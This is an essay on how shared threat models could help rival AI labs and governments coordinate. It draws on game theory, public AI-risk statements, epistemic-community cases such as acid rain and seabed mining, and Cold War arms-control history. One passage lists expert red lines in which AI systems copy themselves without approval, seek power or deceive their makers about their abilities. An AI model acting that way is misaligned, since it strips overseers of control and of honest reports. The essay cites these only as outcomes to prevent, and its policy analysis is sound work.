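Suppose that the true danger point is 100. Some labs' tests put it too high and others too low, so without the report their limits would average about 100. With the report the average is 120, and if r were 0.9, it would be about 127. Adding labs would not correct this, because private errors tend to cancel out as the group grows, while every lab shares the error in the report. Likewise, if a shared threat model leaves out one route to a disaster, several companies may leave the same route unguarded. Morris and Shin add that people who put less weight on private information have less reason to gather it. A lab that relies on a common account might therefore run fewer tests of its own, even though those tests could expose a mistake in the account.

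This does not make secrecy better in general. In the model, a more precise public signal does harm only if r is above 0.5 and a/b is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is never more than 1/8, so the private signals must be more than eight times as precise as the public one. Svensson argued in a 2005 reply, published in a journal in 2006, that the model is ["pro transparency"]() because these conditions are unusual.

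Morris and Shin's formulas support Svensson's (2005) reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, when the signals are equally precise and r is 0.5. In that case, publishing the public signal cuts the average squared error by 44%, compared with 50% if people gave it the right weight. In Hellwig's model of firms that set prices with different information, public announcements always improve welfare.

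The case for publication may be even stronger for AI developers. Rival labs gain from a common limit, because a lab that stops early loses customers to one that stops late, whereas in Morris and Shin's model the group as a whole gains nothing when its members match one another. But a developer knows its own unreleased models much better than any outside author does, and that is when a vague public account could do harm.

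### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The organisers of two well-known public statements on AI said they wanted to create "common knowledge". One of them, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The organisers confirmed signatures by e-mail or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so each signatory could be fairly sure that the other names were genuine.

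After that, none of the three company heads could plausibly think that the other two had never considered the danger. But DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, had not signed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded that he had called such concerns "complete B.S.". It also quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. The leaders of Google's own AI laboratory had signed, so a rival trying to predict Google's behaviour had two different public signals to choose from.

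The sentence does not include an explanation of how extinction might happen, a probability, or a level of capability at which anyone should stop. In the two-lab example, the game changes only when both labs put the probability that a lone racer causes a disaster above 0.20, and a signature does not show whether the signatory's estimate is 0.01 or 0.5. The signatories also did not promise to delay a model, share a test result or accept a rule.

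A signature may also reveal little about a lab's intentions. Whether a lab plans to hold back or to race, it has a motive to sign, because it does better if its rival holds back. Aumann raised this objection to promises in assurance games in 1990. The objection is weaker if signing puts the lab at a disadvantage, and a chief executive who publicly links the company's product to extinction does invite regulation and awkward questions. But that disadvantage is small compared with what a lab loses by postponing a major release.

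The Future of Life Institute launched the second statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has gathered 71,390 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The statement made it common knowledge that opposition to a rush towards superintelligence extended well beyond AI researchers and across party lines.

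Few of the people whose restraint mattered most signed the Superintelligence Statement. Gizmodo pointed out that the organisers had quoted Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, none of whom had signed. Altman, Amodei and Suleyman had all signed a statement about the danger in 2023, but they did not endorse this remedy. Their absence was as public as the signatures, but harder to interpret. A chief executive might not sign because he thinks a prohibition is the wrong policy, because he fears that only his own company would honour it, or because he intends to build superintelligence first. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urges employees to press their leaders to sign, so that it is harder for those leaders to dismiss coordination as impossible.

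The 2025 statement came closer than its predecessor to naming a line, but the line is not a clear focal point. The signature page describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only "most" cognitive tasks, a threshold that a developer would reach sooner. Supporters also described the remedy differently. In the same release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said experts wanted to ban a race to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Signing did not oblige anyone to stop work, and no one was responsible for deciding when the two conditions had been met.

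Company leaders have since put more in writing. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published detailed views within five weeks, and that they gave the same diagnosis and proposed similar regulation. Amodei also signed the employees' petition on slowing development later that month (Fortune, 2026).

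## How expert networks carry one account into rival governments

The statements of 2023 and 2025 showed governments that many prominent people feared advanced AI, but gave officials in Washington and Beijing no advice on what their own country should do about it. Officials usually turn to experts for that advice. If the experts in two rival capitals give the same answer, the two governments may adopt similar policies even though neither trusts the other.

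The political scientist Peter Haas called such experts an epistemic community. His *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a collection on the subject, defines this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things. They have common values, which give them a reason to act. They hold the same beliefs about what causes a problem, and so about how each policy would affect it. They agree on what counts as good evidence. They also have a common policy enterprise, which means that they apply their skills to the same set of problems in the belief that this will make people better off. A lobby may share the values and the aim, but it will usually keep asking for the same policy after the evidence has turned against it.

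Haas's account starts with uncertainty. A government may not know what its interests are if the outcome depends on other states' choices, or if nobody can fully estimate the consequences of acting. Raw data won't help much, so its leaders look for people who can explain the processes involved. They ask these experts for advice and then delegate work to them. Experts who gain posts in ministries and international secretariats can make their influence last. When members of one expert community do this in several countries, those countries' policies start to converge. Leaders whom the experts have persuaded may also influence other governments, and the institutions they set up can keep cooperation going after the states that first pushed for it can no longer compel others.

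According to Haas, the information governments seek from such experts does not include guesses about other states' intentions. This limits what experts can do in a race. In the two-lab example, they could convince both labs of the danger, but each lab also had to expect its rival to hold back. Experts might help with that indirectly. If a government knows its rival's advisers and knows that the minister listens to them, it has some reason to think the rival sees the danger too.

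### Pollution in the Mediterranean

Haas developed the theory in a 1989 article on the Mediterranean, *Do Regimes Matter?* The coastal states included Israel and several Arab countries that were formally at war with it, as well as Greece and Turkey. In the early 1970s their governments could see oil on the beaches but had little idea how much pollution there was or how much came from ships, factories, farms and sewers.

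Mediterranean governments turned to the UN Environment Programme and marine scientists for help with pollution. In 1975 the governments adopted an action plan in Barcelona that included joint pollution monitoring and research, in which more than 80 laboratories took part. The UN supplied equipment and training, so poorer countries did not have to rely on figures from richer neighbours. Scientists from the network went on to advise their governments, and some gained authority over policy.

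The rules then grew stricter. Two 1976 protocols dealt with dumping from ships and aircraft and with emergencies such as oil spills. A 1980 protocol covered pollution from land, which required governments to regulate their own industries and sewage. Algeria had at first seen pollution control as a threat to its industrial development, but it joined the convention in 1981 and the protocol on land-based pollution in 1983.

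Haas found that governments supported the plan most strongly where the experts had gained the most influence. The 1992 collection looked for the same pattern elsewhere by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time and between countries with and without an active expert community. These comparisons are better evidence than a list of signatures, but governments that promoted marine scientists may have been those that already wanted cleaner water. Stricter rules also don't guarantee a cleaner sea, since ministries tend to choose measures they can administer.

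### The acid rain model

In two other negotiations, governments on opposing sides accepted one computer model as a description of the problem. One was about acid rain, a dispute that crossed the iron curtain because the wind carried sulphur dioxide from power stations in one country to lakes and forests in another. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, began developing a model called RAINS in 1983. It linked each country's pollution, and the cost of cutting it, to where the wind carried the pollution and how it affected the environment. According to *Acid Rain*, a chapter on the model's history, a policymaker could choose a country's future energy use and a pollution control strategy, and see the consequences.

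Its most important idea was the critical load, the amount of acid that an ecosystem can absorb each year without long-term damage. Limestone soils have a high critical load because they neutralise acid, while granitic soils have a low one. To see why this mattered, take a simplified example in which countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and 40% of A's emissions and 10% of B's fall on one group of lakes. The lakes receive 50 units but can tolerate only 30. Cutting emissions by one unit costs €1 million in A and €3 million in B.

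If both countries cut emissions by 40%, the lakes receive 30 units and the total cost is €160 million, of which B pays €120 million. If A alone cuts its emissions by half, the lakes also receive 30 units and the total cost is only €50 million, but A pays all of it. If B gave A €30 million, both would pay less than under equal cuts. The countries can use the model to find this saving, but they still have to negotiate the payment.

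*How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) describes how negotiators agreed in 1985 to cut sulphur emissions by a flat 30% and planned to follow this with a uniform 60% cut. In 1992 they asked IIASA to analyse alternatives. Under one, sulphur would exceed the critical load in only 7% of ecosystems, compared with 30% in 1990. With minor changes, this scenario became the basis of the 1994 Oslo Protocol, which set different targets for different countries. Hordijk and Amann estimate that it saved several billion euros a year compared with equal cuts. Negotiators took time to accept the different targets because a uniform cut looks fair and unequal cuts can distort competition.

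They say governments trusted RAINS for several reasons. Its builders came from many countries, and scientific organisations in both East and West funded the institute. The team reviewed the input data with each country and published it. Officials could learn to use the model in a few hours and use it to explore their own questions. Both men led work on RAINS, so they aren't neutral judges of its importance, but a suspicious government could check the procedures they describe.

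The order of events weakens the case for RAINS as a bridge between rivals. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that governments took the first step in 1985 and agreed on the first ozone convention without an integrated model. The 1985 step came during the Cold War, while the Oslo Protocol came after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The model therefore seems to have helped governments that already accepted the problem to divide the work more sensibly, with less evidence that it persuaded enemies to start cooperating.

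### The seabed mining model

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, had to decide who could mine metal-rich nodules on the deep ocean floor and what mining companies should pay to an international authority. Developing countries wanted large payments, while the industrial countries, whose companies had the technology, wanted small ones. No one had mined the deep seabed commercially, so neither side knew how much a mining company could afford to pay.

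A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a model of the technology and economics of such a mine. Roger Fisher and William Ury describe its effect in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981). India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted no initial fee at all. According to the model, a fee that large, due years before a mine earned any revenue, would make mining almost impossible, but a company could afford some initial fee. The Indian representative reconsidered his position, and the Americans, who had relied mainly on figures from mining companies, changed theirs.

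*The computer as mediator*, which examines four negotiations that used models, explains why this can work. If a model appears independent and credible, adversaries can move away from entrenched positions without "conceding" to each other. India could lower its demand because the model's figures did not support it, which is easier to defend at home than giving in to Washington. J. D. Nyhart, who led the MIT project, makes a related argument with Samarasan in *The Elements of Negotiation Management* (1987). They propose that negotiators who build a model together discuss how the parts of a problem fit together instead of defending positions, and discover which of their private assumptions are unrealistic. The paper does not test these hypotheses.

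The fees were only one part of the dispute. In July 1982 the US government announced that it would not sign the finished convention (Brown, *Deep‐Sea Mining*, 1983). Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) link the industrial states' rejection of the seabed rules to how the new authority would make decisions. The model simulated a mine's cash flow, which had no bearing on how many votes each country should have. In 1994 governments revised the rules and dropped most of the detailed payment terms that the model had helped them settle. *The computer as mediator* warns that a model's kind of rationality may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values clash.

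An expert network on AI would probably do best on a narrow question, such as how many months a certain safety test adds to development. It would do much less to settle whether the United States or China should lead.

### Bargaining, framing and cohesion

James Sebenius, who had served in the US delegation at the Law of the Sea conference, thought Haas's theory left out bargaining. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (Sebenius, 1992), he objects to treating cooperation as something that either happens or does not, because this hides who gets what and whether the parties missed a better deal. In the acid rain example, both countries might accept the science completely and still disagree about who pays. Sebenius regards an epistemic community as a coalition of believers that has to win over or defeat people with other interests.

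Haas can accept much of this, since he writes in his essay that power limits what experts achieve. As a limiting case, he uses John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, in which experts could agree only in areas away from the "political whirl". The two accounts also fit together, because experts influence what governments think they are bargaining over, and bargaining then determines the terms.

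But Sebenius's approach also implies that parties can sometimes reach a deal more easily when their beliefs differ, which complicates the case for shared threat models. Suppose that two labs consider a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if a stated event occurs or if rivals do the same. Each would stop training if its model passed a certain test of autonomous research, and stopping would cost $10 billion. A sceptical lab that puts the chance of its model passing at 5% expects the promise to cost it $0.5 billion. A worried lab that puts the chance at 50% expects a cost of $5 billion, but it also expects the promise to prevent a disaster. Both might sign if they agreed on the test and on how to verify the result, even if they still disagreed about how likely a pass was. However, the sceptic may try to withdraw if its model passes.

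Karen Litfin questioned whether experts carry knowledge into politics intact. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994) she studied the talks that produced the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Scientists had not yet established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and negotiators officially set the hole aside. American officials who favoured deep cuts framed the science in terms of how chlorine would build up in the atmosphere over decades. European governments, which had chemical industries to protect, used the remaining uncertainty to argue for a more modest limit. The final cut of 50% was a political compromise, and no scientific result had pointed to that specific figure. Litfin concluded that the people who interpret knowledge for politicians, whom she called knowledge brokers, strongly influence what that knowledge seems to require, and that interests shape their interpretations.

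Later events partly support Haas. After researchers linked the ozone hole to industrial chemicals, governments agreed in 1990 to completely phase out the main ones. Interested parties seem most able to influence how the science is framed when evidence is thin. For AI, this suggests that experts will find it easier to defend a single account of biological misuse, where researchers can run trials, than one of loss of control.

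By 2013 the theory had changed little since Haas's collection. Cross wrote in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that most researchers had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases, which makes it hard to learn why some communities fail. Cross argues that other professionals, such as diplomats and military officers, can also form epistemic communities, and that a community's influence depends on its internal cohesion. Members who have similar training, meet often and share professional norms are more likely to persuade governments. It is unclear how much cohesion a community needs, since the American arms control experts Adler studied in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) were several factions with some common ground.

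### Does AI have an epistemic community?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe an AI safety community that grew out of the study of threats to human survival and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce one another. Members now work in AI companies, universities and policy organisations. Haas described this kind of placement, but Ahmed and colleagues see it as a reason to scrutinise the community's claims, because its moral convictions and its claims to knowledge are closely linked. Researchers in AI ethics, who focus on present harms, are mostly outside the community.

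That community is largely Western. The network that includes China is looser, and it has some of Haas's four features more clearly than others.

The network's members share the values of avoiding a global catastrophe and keeping AI under human control. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, has brought together Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell with Chinese colleagues including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. At the 2024 meeting in Venice, participants warned that loss of human control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. These values are narrower than the ones Ahmed and colleagues describe, and people can share them without accepting effective altruism. But the organisers invite people who take such dangers seriously, so their agreement is weak evidence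 of what Chinese or Western experts think in general.

The experts also share some causal beliefs. At their 2024 meeting in Beijing, they named five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about whether they can do any of these things. Chinese and Western signatories therefore agree on which outcomes to prevent, but the list gives much less detail about the steps that lead to each one.

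The first *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts under Bengio's chairmanship and published in January 2025, found broad agreement that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. Experts disagreed about whether it would happen in the future. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition still found wide disagreement, even though models had improved greatly. Neither edition breaks these opinions down by nationality, so a reader can't tell whether Chinese and Western contributors were divided differently. The disagreement is at least partly among Western experts, as Yann LeCun's rejection of the 2023 statement showed.

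Common tests of validity are the weakest of the four. Experts can't yet agree on which kind of trial shows that a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, let alone on what would show that a system is close to escaping control. Acid rain negotiators were much further ahead, because they could measure how much sulphur fell on a lake. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is an attempt to fill this gap. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of leading American companies and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, met in April 2025 to plan research. They divided it into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Chinese and Western researchers thus agree that they need better ways to measure risk.

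The experts have only partly formed a common policy enterprise. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants in the International Dialogues called on developers to give safety assurances before deployment and on governments to set red lines that outsiders could verify. But the Singapore document covers only research and, like the *International AI Safety Report*, makes no policy recommendations to governments.

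### Access to governments

According to Haas, shared beliefs have little effect until the people who hold them gain some authority. AI experts have gained some. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who co-wrote the Singapore document, has chaired a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Britain and the United States both recruited AI safety researchers to government institutes that test models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), reports that US and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety papers since 2017, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Cooperation between the two governments is much more limited.

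Track II dialogues, which are talks between unofficial experts from rival states, often held with their governments' knowledge, offer another route. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants have produced a glossary of AI terms so that officials who later meet can check that they mean the same thing. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, discusses both sides' concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. These concerns are about people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. A shared vocabulary is a modest result for seven years' work, but such dialogues may be more useful for the contacts they keep open than for the documents they produce.

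Experts can also lose their access to government quickly. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to competitiveness in its mission. In February 2026 *Time* reported that the United States had declined to back the second *International AI Safety Report*, after backing the first. The same month, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who include American and Chinese scientists, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Official American support had weakened between the two editions of the report even though the evidence of danger had grown stronger. This fits Haas's warning about power better than his hope for convergence, and it suggests that a change of government can matter more than new evidence. American experts could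 still work with Chinese colleagues, but they had less chance of influencing their own government with the results.

Some subjects are also too sensitive for rival experts to share. Bucknall and colleagues assess whether joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opening for sabotage. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involve sensitive national security information. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols and verification methods, which let one party check what another is doing, more suitable. This complicates the expectation that rivals will coordinate most closely on biological weapons because the steps are best understood there. Governments may let their experts tell a rival less as the experts describe those steps more precisely and gather better evidence for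 each one.

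## What the American–Soviet nuclear dialogues achieved

From 1957, American and Soviet scientists met regularly to discuss weapons that their governments kept secret. The best-known result of these meetings is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the two countries agreed to leave almost all of their territory undefended against each other's missiles. The usual explanation for this seemingly strange agreement is that American experts worked out why missile defences were dangerous and convinced their Soviet colleagues, who then convinced the Kremlin. If that is right, the treaty may be the clearest case of a shared threat model leading rivals to give something up.

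### The argument against missile defence

Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* divides the American argument against missile defences into two claims, that they would speed up the arms race and that they would make a crisis more likely to turn into nuclear war.

Suppose that two rival countries each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and that a surprise attack would destroy 80% of them. Each country considers the 200 surviving warheads enough to deter the other. If one country then builds 150 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, only 50 of its rival's 200 surviving warheads would get through. To get at least 200 through again, the rival could build another 750 missiles or, much more cheaply, put two warheads on each existing missile. Both options increase the total number of warheads.

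The interceptors also make striking first more advantageous. If their owner waits to be attacked, 850 of the rival's 1,000 warheads arrive, compared with 50 if the owner attacks first. A leader who expects war anyway therefore has a reason to start it, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even sooner.

Adler traces the theory to a group of American strategists and scientists of the 1950s and early 1960s. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy bombers and missiles. Schelling wrote about steps that enemies could take to make each other less afraid of attack. Jerome Wiesner, who directed the staff of a government study on defence, became convinced that nothing could protect the American population in a major nuclear war. Most senior officers found these ideas odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not even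 aim at Soviet forces. In Adler's account, the theory led to a treaty only after the US government had adopted it as a basis for negotiation.

### Pugwash and Glassboro

The Pugwash Conferences brought together scientists from both sides and from non-aligned countries. When the conferences began, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss security with each other. People who met there later arranged smaller meetings, including those of a Soviet–American study group. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty chaired the group, according to Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*.

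In 1964 American scientists told senior Soviet colleagues that a determined enemy could defeat any missile defence and that building one would set off a new arms race. They proposed a treaty to limit such systems (von Hippel, 1989, *Arms Control Physics*). The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after several informal meetings.

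The Soviet leaders were harder to persuade. President Lyndon Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and had his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, explain the case for limiting missile defenses over lunch. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were much more of a problem. He was also still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones, and he accused the Americans of taking a commercial approach. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave the standard Soviet reply that his country needed protection against American missiles.

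The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk, but the subject was not new to him. The British foreign secretary had raised it with him in London in February, according to notes the Archive published. Kosygin offered to discuss missile defences if the talks also covered offensive weapons, and McNamara said he wanted that. But Kosygin thought such talks could achieve little while the Vietnam War continued.

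Formal negotiations began in November 1969. The treaty signed in May 1972 allowed each country to defend two sites, its capital and one missile field. Two years later the two countries cut this to one site each. A separate agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers, so Kosygin got the limits on both offense and defense that he had asked for.

### Did Soviet leaders accept the theory?

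Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case that the dialogues influenced Soviet policy. Soviet scientists in Pugwash had personal and institutional ties to the small group of leaders who decided on arms control, and the government kept track of what its delegates discussed. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist favoured limits on missile defences and a military official opposed them, and their public disagreement caught the leaders' attention. Soviet officials later repeated the American arguments for limiting defences, both in public and in private.

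The dialogues could plausibly have influenced Soviet policy through Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences. Leonid Brezhnev relied heavily on his advice on strategy, according to interviews from the last days of the Soviet Union described in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). Keldysh opposed large investments in missile defence. He was a superior of the scientists who went to Pugwash and probably discussed arms control with them.

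Most of this evidence shows only that the scientists had an opportunity to influence the Soviet leaders. Hardly any record survives of what they told the leaders, and the main witnesses to the delegation head's change of mind were the Americans who had been trying to change it. Soviet negotiators may have borrowed American reasoning because it was the easiest way to show that they wanted a deal. Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. In one, the leaders still had hopes for missile defence, and the scientists' warnings made the difference. In the other, the leaders' technical advisers had already concluded that missile defence would not work, so the leaders would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban.

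Events after the treaty fit the second explanation a little better. In 1983, when Ronald Reagan proposed a new missile defence programme, a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes the letter, in which the scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that defences were futile and counterproductive. But they wanted help against Reagan's programme, so they had a reason to flatter the Americans. A decision with no American audience is better evidence. According to the physicist Richard Garwin, a Communist Party review around 1980 rejected a plan for interceptors in orbit because they would be expensive and easy to destroy. Neither reason depends on the American theory of stability.

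Other writers deny that Moscow accepted mutual vulnerability. In *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War* (1977), the historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet strategists rejected the idea that nuclear war would be mutual suicide and believed the better-prepared country could win. In 1976 he had led Team B, a panel of outside experts who reviewed American intelligence on the Soviet Union. Official estimates then moved towards the panel's view.

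Much of the evidence for a Soviet plan to win a nuclear war came from estimates of how accurately Soviet missiles could hit American silos. American intelligence estimated that half the warheads from the improved missiles the Soviet Union began testing in 1977 would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) found from Soviet records that the distance was about 350 to 400 metres.

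Missile accuracy greatly affects how many silos survive an attack. Suppose that two warheads attack each of 1,000 silos, that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 metres, and that misses are normally distributed. If half of the warheads land within 250 metres of their targets, about 140 silos survive. If half land within 400 metres, about 460 survive. Podvig concludes that the Soviet force barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. He also describes a fierce internal debate around 1970, known as the "small civil war", which ended in a decision to build better-protected missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. Together, that decision and the weakness of the missiles are strong evidence against Pipes's argument, although weak missiles alone don't prove peaceful intentions.

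In interviews commissioned for the Pentagon by Andrew Marshall, retired Soviet officials described a 1968 Defense Ministry study which concluded that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. They also described an exercise in 1972, the year the ABM Treaty was signed, in which Brezhnev trembled when officers asked him to press a button, and asked his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. The officials had reasons to present themselves as cautious, and Marshall was not entirely satisfied with the findings. But the officials also admitted to unflattering things, including a drive for superiority in missile numbers.

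In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long give a different reason for rejecting the American theory as a description of Soviet thinking. They find that Soviet planners, whom Pipes saw as confident of victory, doubted whether their forces could survive an American attack and worked hard to keep the ability to retaliate. In his later book, *The Revolution That Failed*, Green argues that nuclear stalemate is fragile and that states have rational grounds for seeking an advantage, according to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*. The Arms Control Association's review, also titled *The Revolution That Failed*, objects that the Cold War ended without the wars and crises one might expect from such fragility, as Green concedes. Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) also sides with the older view.

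Shared reasoning could also make each side more afraid of the other. American theorists taught that missiles too vulnerable to survive an attack were useful mainly for striking first. Soviet officers saw in satellite photographs that American silos were poorly covered and close together, and concluded that the United States was planning to strike first. American analysts drew the same conclusion about the Soviet Union from its large land-based missiles. Soviet officials understood this objection but kept building the missiles because they were cheaper and geography made submarines harder for the Soviet Union to use.

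By the 1980s both governments spoke of "strategic stability". *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each used the phrase to justify its own aims in the next round of arms talks, and that the resulting START I treaty of 1991 reflected the American meaning. On this account, the shared vocabulary let the United States, as the stronger party, press its advantage in respectable terms.

### A shared theory or overlapping interests

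A government gains from a mutual ban if the harm it expects from its rival's defences, plus the money it saves, exceeds the value it places on its own defences. It does not have to believe that its own defences are dangerous. In the example above, a country with 200 surviving warheads has a strong reason to want its rival's 150 interceptors removed, whatever it thinks about crisis stability. The anxious Soviet planners Green and Long describe would therefore have had a stronger motive to sign than planners who felt secure.

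Interests can also explain why Moscow's answer changed after Glassboro. In mid-1967 the Soviet Union had roughly half as many intercontinental missiles as the United States, which had 1,054. By 1970, according to Podvig's figures, it had 1,254 of the newer types alone. A freeze would have left it far behind in 1967 but now left it level or ahead. Soviet missile defence projects had also gone poorly, while the United States had begun building its own system. Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted some kind of arms control success.

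Still, interests alone don't explain why defensive weapons became the subject of a treaty. In 1967 most people thought missile defenses were obviously harmless, and Kosygin said more or less that. American strategists explained why defenses should be limited and proposed limiting them, and Pugwash gave influential Soviet scientists years to get used to both the argument and the proposal. It seems most likely that the two governments considered such a treaty because of the strategists' theory and agreed to it because it served their interests.

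The theory was less successful as a forecast. It held that defences drove the arms race, so limiting them should have slowed it. But the 1972 agreements did not restrict the number of warheads on each missile, and by 1979 the Soviet Union had almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles carrying more than 3,000 warheads. Rani doubts that the Soviet build-up would have been much faster without the treaty. The treaty probably helped most by making later agreements easier to negotiate. It lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller powers. Russia still defended the theory, which it had learned from Americans.

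### Nuclear winter

In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists tried to warn their governments about a danger that nuclear war posed to both countries, whichever side attacked. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a study in *Science* of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. Their model, which treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, predicted that land temperatures could fall to between −15°C and −25°C after a nuclear exchange of several thousand megatons. A country that launched a first strike might therefore starve even if the other side did not retaliate.

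In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a three-dimensional model of the whole atmosphere on a very coarse grid and also found severe cooling. American and Soviet scientists discussed the results in public by satellite link that autumn, and in December they appeared together at a forum in the US Senate. The Soviet result was weaker confirmation than it appeared to an audience, because the Soviet researchers had adapted an older American climate model and taken their smoke estimates from American work. An error in those estimates would have affected both results.

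American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Moscow was exploiting nuclear winter for propaganda. A Soviet defector later claimed that the KGB had invented the idea, which is hard to believe, since Paul Crutzen and John Birks, working in the West, had published the first paper on the smoke from a nuclear war in 1982. The accusation of exploitation is more plausible, because Soviet officials used the findings against American weapons programmes while the Soviet stockpile kept growing. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a better American model, reported much milder cooling, and the early estimates lost some of their authority.

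Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act, though he was recalling, fifteen years later, his reasons for something he was proud of. Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet military analysts had already discussed drastic effects on the climate before American scientists wrote about nuclear winter, so the exchange may have told Moscow little that was new. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Congress in 1985 that the findings strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, while critics of the arms race thought they supported deep cuts. The two camps partly agreed on how nuclear war would affect the climate, but this did not bring them closer on what to do about it.

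### Smaller agreements

When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, they jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had been saying this since 1982, so the words were not a concession. The joint declaration mattered because each leader could now quote the other to his own generals and allies, and because it contradicted the belief Pipes had attributed to Moscow. It did not limit any weapons, and the next year the two men failed to agree on deep cuts because Reagan would not accept the limits Gorbachev wanted on missile defence. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the sentence in January 2022, and within two months Russia was making nuclear threats over Ukraine.

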